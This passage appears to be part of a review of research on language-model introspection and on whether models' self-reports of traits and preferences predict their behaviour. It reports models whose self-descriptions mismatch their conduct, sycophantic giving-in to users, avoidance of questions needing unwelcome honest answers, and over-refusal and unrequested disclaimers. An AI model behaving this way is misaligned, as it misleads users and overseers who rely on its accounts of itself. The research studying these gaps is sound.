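Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that such detection is "content-agnostic". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) summarise this view as the claim that models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify the injected concept.

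Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the injected concept. A model could often do this by detecting only a disturbance and then writing whichever word had become most likely, because injecting "ocean" also makes a model more likely to write about oceans in reply to unrelated questions. Such a model would be reporting what came to mind, which the experimenter had determined.

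Singh and colleagues question whether the model in Lindsey's experiment detected that a researcher had altered its activations. The model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with altered activations, so a correct answer could have depended on either fact. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a misleading prompt, which said that the model was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

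The open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B at first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a reasonable number of injected thoughts with very few false alarms. But they also classified many of the misleading prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues then let them choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama performed close to chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed the three-way test.

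A model is wrong if it reports that someone altered its activations when they only altered the prompt, but it may not lack introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice that she is in a bad mood without realising that the rain caused it. They couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations. Their results show that a model can pass the original test through a general sensitivity to anything unusual, but not that Claude passed it that way.

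Their paper also re-examines a test in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier served as a kind of outside observer. It had only the input words, without the activations of any later layer, and did as well as the models or better. Success on the test therefore didn't require access to those activations, although it had seemed to. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

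### Information that a model has but doesn't report

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to check whether they contain information about an alteration that the model fails to report. They then compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* with eight open models, all much smaller than the largest current ones. The models' answers would have identified the altered trial in a pair of one altered and one unaltered trial 50.07% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. Probes detected the alteration with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported less confidence in it when Ferrara had altered its activations.

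Training can correct this failure. After training in this kind of report, a model classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials without a mistake, including kinds of alteration that it hadn't practised on. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected state that the researchers call pain. The state changed a model's behaviour and a probe could detect it. Without training, though, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. With training, the model could learn to name the state without error.

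*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced how three open models produced correct reports. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The models identified the right word in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for a random choice among the words. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the trials without an injection.

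The researchers then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any change. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a trial without an injection, the model became more likely to answer "none", even though the injection was still there. One or two heads in a later layer affected which word the model named. When they redirected these heads to another word, the model usually named that word instead.

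This is strong evidence that the reports depended on the internal change, because altering the steps in between changed the reports accordingly. It also shows how a model could contain information about where a change occurred and still answer that there was none. But the task didn't require the model to identify the concept, so the result doesn't answer Lederman and Mahowald. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so accuracy is higher than it would be for concepts in general.

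Locating a change may not require much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They tested versions that its developers had published from throughout its training. Early on, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of that training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Even before any training, when the model's weights were random, a probe was right 37.2% of the time.

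An alteration therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and the model learns to use something like it much later, though Rubin and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the same trace as the probe. The model located 89.6% of alterations made at layer 0 but only 37.7% of those made at layer 6. Half of the alterations were random lists of numbers with no meaning. Even if the model located all the others, it must have located at least 79% of these to reach 89.6% overall, so it didn't need to recognise a concept to locate an alteration.

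Finding a disturbed sentence is also very different from explaining an answer. OLMo 3.1-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, had the 77-point gap between messages and tools in the study by Gema and colleagues. When its answer followed a preference that came through a tool, its chain of thought stated the decision to follow it at most 23% of the time.

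## Do AI systems' descriptions of their traits and preferences predict what they do?

Before Ruth takes career advice from an AI system, she might want to know whether it tends to be cautious or impulsive. She could watch it advise hundreds of people, but asking it takes much less work. For that reason, researchers and developers often give language models the kinds of questionnaires that psychologists give people. The answers are useful to Ruth only if they predict the advice she will get.

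### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A researcher asks a model to rate a statement such as "I am someone who is reliable" on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the model's output is partly random, she asks many times. She may also vary the background instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The model's score is the average of its answers.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) adapted four tasks from psychology to sample AI models' behaviour and test whether the models' self-reported trait scores predict it.

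| Task | What the model does | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost points | Risk-taking |
| Word matching | Pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Social bias |
| Factual questions | Answers, says how confident it is, then reviews the answer and says so again | Honesty about what it knows |
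| Moral dilemmas | Answers alone, then again after a user disagrees | Sycophancy, or giving in to the user |

Han and colleagues first compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less between runs on five of the six traits measured.

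The researchers then gave the tasks to 12 trained assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only about 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had weak and inconsistent effects on how often it gave in to a user.

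However, Han and colleagues analysed each model and task separately, so they mostly compared runs of the same model. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, those answers can predict little about how its behaviour varies between runs, just as ratings of benevolence predict little when almost everyone rates it highly. Ruth would want to know whether a system that calls itself cautious is more cautious than one that doesn't, and researchers have to compare different models to find out.

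### Questions written for models

The questions may also have been the wrong ones, since psychologists developed the Big Five to describe differences between people, and models may differ in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this objection with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Their answers fell into five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and extra offers).

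Each model then answered 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 samples of behaviour. Three AI judges rated all the samples for the five traits, and a group of 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with AI judges' ratings | Human ratings with AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
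| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of them was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noisy human ratings can't explain this, because four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for measurement error. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

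Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction, but with only 25 models the uncorrected figure could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). If the correlation is real, it probably reflects how often a model adds things nobody asked for.

The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual standards, even though the answers were barely valid. Items about the same trait agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement, was at least 0.93 for every trait), and models' scores barely changed between runs. But the answers were reliable only while the format stayed the same. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, the models' ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (an average correlation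 of −0.07).

On responsiveness, models' self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings (0.53) much better than the human ratings (0.18). The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.042, with no correction for multiple tests). If the difference is real, a developer who checks models' self-reports only against AI judges could conclude that the self-reports are accurate when human readers would disagree.

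### Advice that doesn't match the self-description

Contreras's everyday requests may have given models little chance to show some of the traits. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questions to behaviour more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They reworded statements from human questionnaires as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in other people's shoes became a recommendation to do so. They also wrote scenarios in which a user asks for advice and one of two options fits the statement. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings. Grok 4 told her to book, while a group of ten people all preferred to wait.

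The researchers compared self-ratings with advice only in scenarios on which people disagreed, so that a model wouldn't seem inconsistent for giving the obviously sensible answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

This contrast is weaker evidence against the self-ratings than it seems, because a 3 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive recommendations. The instructions also made models choose one option when they might otherwise have hedged. But the self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others, and that result doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies. So if Ruth chose the system that described itself as least impulsive, she might not get the most cautious advice.

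### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models. They asked the models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more (stated preferences), then asked them to choose between two actions in dilemmas where such values conflicted (revealed preferences). They ranked 16 values by each method and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

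When models had to pick a side in both tasks, agreement between the tasks varied widely across models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the ranking, so weak preferences no longer affected it. Forced choices may also have exaggerated people's weak preferences in the experiment on saving men or women.

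When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many gave neutral answers so often that few choices were left to rank, and a ranking based on few choices is mostly noise, so the drop doesn't mean that they acted against their stated values. The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher allows. Giving models their own stated ranking as an instruction didn't reliably bring their choices closer to it, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

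### Naming what mattered most

Asking for a single reason is simpler than asking for a ranking of 16 values. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four model families choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, and the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted weights to each model's earlier choices and used them to work out how much each attribute contributed to a new one:

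contribution = fitted weight × (level in option A − level in option B)

The researchers counted the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the one that drove it. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. The attribute the models named matched the calculated driver 61% of the time, ranging from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extra reasoning.

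The overall rate probably understates what the models could report. When the fitted weights predicted the wrong choice, the calculated driver favoured the option the model had rejected, so a model that named a reason for its actual choice could not match it. The weights predicted the choice correctly in 80.4% of cases. If all the matches came from those cases, the rate among them was about 76%.

A model could also lose points by naming the attribute it weights most in general instead of the one that contributed most to a particular choice. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and effectiveness 0.8, and drug A is one level better on safety and two levels better on effectiveness. Safety contributes 1.2 and effectiveness 1.6, so effectiveness counts as the driver even though safety has more weight. Reporting the weights themselves is a different task, and models in earlier experiments did it fairly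 well after training on a character's choices.

In two further versions, the researchers replaced one attribute of the drugs with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border. Models named it at most 0.3% of the time, and it rarely drove their choices. But they could get this right without self-knowledge, since anyone would guess that a label's border doesn't affect a patient's health.

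### Choosing a task and then doing it

All of these choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the tasks took similar amounts of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

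In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues had earlier let models write whatever they liked, and an AI model labelled 84% of the resulting essays contemplative. The researchers then wrote questions that would lead to similar text, and nearly every model preferred these to questions real people had asked. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated this aversion at 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means a model would choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time. A model could therefore rate honesty highly and still avoid the questions that test it, much as Martin praises candour but never tells a client anything unwelcome.

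The researchers call these preferences "revealed" because the models had to do what they chose. Students gambling their own winnings could lose money, but nobody knows whether converting 80 temperatures instead of 40 is any worse for a model. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. Even so, several models strongly favoured the option listed first, or the one listed second, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. In a third experiment, on tasks from various occupations, they also cut the work off early to save money, without telling the models in advance.

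The results suggest that models have fairly stable tendencies. But the researchers did not separately ask the models which tasks they liked, so the results don't show whether models can report these tendencies.

### Rating a state from 0 to 9

Researchers also ask models to rate their current state, sometimes to assess whether AI systems have well-being that matters morally. Such a rating doesn't obviously predict any behaviour, but researchers can compare it with the model's activations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) made this comparison for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models, all much smaller than the largest current ones. Its happiness probe was a score calculated from the activations, which was high when a model followed an instruction to write happily and low when it followed one to write sadly.

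The models held 100 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so they wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. Over the ten turns, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus went up on average, while the probe scores went down.

The ratings matched the probes much better once the model had read the question. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, probe scores from before the question accounted for an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and scores from just before the model gave its rating accounted for 13.6%. The question itself moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply.

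The shift in scores may come from switching from conversation to giving a number, since a question about the length of the model's last response moved them just as far. The later scores may also partly reflect the rating that the model is about to give. So the shift doesn't show that asking a model whether it is happy makes it happier or sadder. But a researcher can learn little from the number about the model's state during the conversation.

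The ratings depend partly on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations along the direction that a probe measured, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. However, the rating was linked more closely to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32. Models' ratings of their own state were also closely related to their ratings of how the user seemed, so a happiness rating of 7 may reflect the general tone of the conversation. Larger models' ratings did not match the right probe more closely within the range of sizes tested.

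### Asking and acting in the same conversation

If a question changes a model's activations, it could also change what the model does next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific intentions, then gave them tasks like those in *The Personality Illusion*. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it was cautious, as a personality questionnaire might. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

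The researchers put the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation across runs of the same model.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about what it knows | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation over these three tasks was 0.40, close to the figure for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The average leaves out the word-matching task, where the correlation was −0.59. On that task, a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, which would have misled a developer who took the stated intention at face value. The researchers had expected this reversal because people sometimes show it when they try to suppress a bias.

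The 0.40 is also partly due to the questions changing how the models behaved. Each set of questions described a way of behaving, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt it without being told to. This effect was clearest for sycophancy. The models described themselves fairly consistently whether or not the task came in the same conversation (0.59), but their behaviour in one set-up had no relation to their behaviour in the other (−0.02).

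When the models described themselves in one conversation and acted in another, only 2 of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive link overall between their descriptions and their behavior. Separate conversations are the fairer comparison with people, who usually act some time after they fill in a questionnaire. They are also closer to Ruth's situation, since the system advising her has no access to its answers in its developer's tests.

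### Where the comparison with people breaks down

As with models, people's answers depend on the format of the question, and their broad traits predict single acts poorly. But people's ratings of themselves mostly agree well with those of people who know them, whereas models' self-reports in Contreras's study hardly matched human raters' ratings of them. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because friends have known a person for years and have heard her describe herself, while Contreras's raters judged each model from about a dozen answers.

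D.B. described himself much as his daughter did even though he couldn't remember how he had behaved, presumably by drawing on a summary he had stored over the years. So a model's inability to remember earlier conversations may not be enough to explain why its self-descriptions don't match its behaviour. Contreras suggests that developers' training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making them behave that way. This would explain why the answers are so consistent, but nobody has yet tested it by tracking self-descriptions and behaviour together through training.

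When a model fills in a questionnaire, it is also less clear whom the answers describe. Ruth is the same person when she answers and when she goes to work, but a developer can give one model many different characters through its instructions. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 30 such characters. They mostly made a model's self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not make its behaviour match those descriptions any more closely. If a company instructs Ruth's AI adviser to act as a prudent career counsellor, the adviser will probably describe itself as prudent but may still tell her to resign tomorrow.
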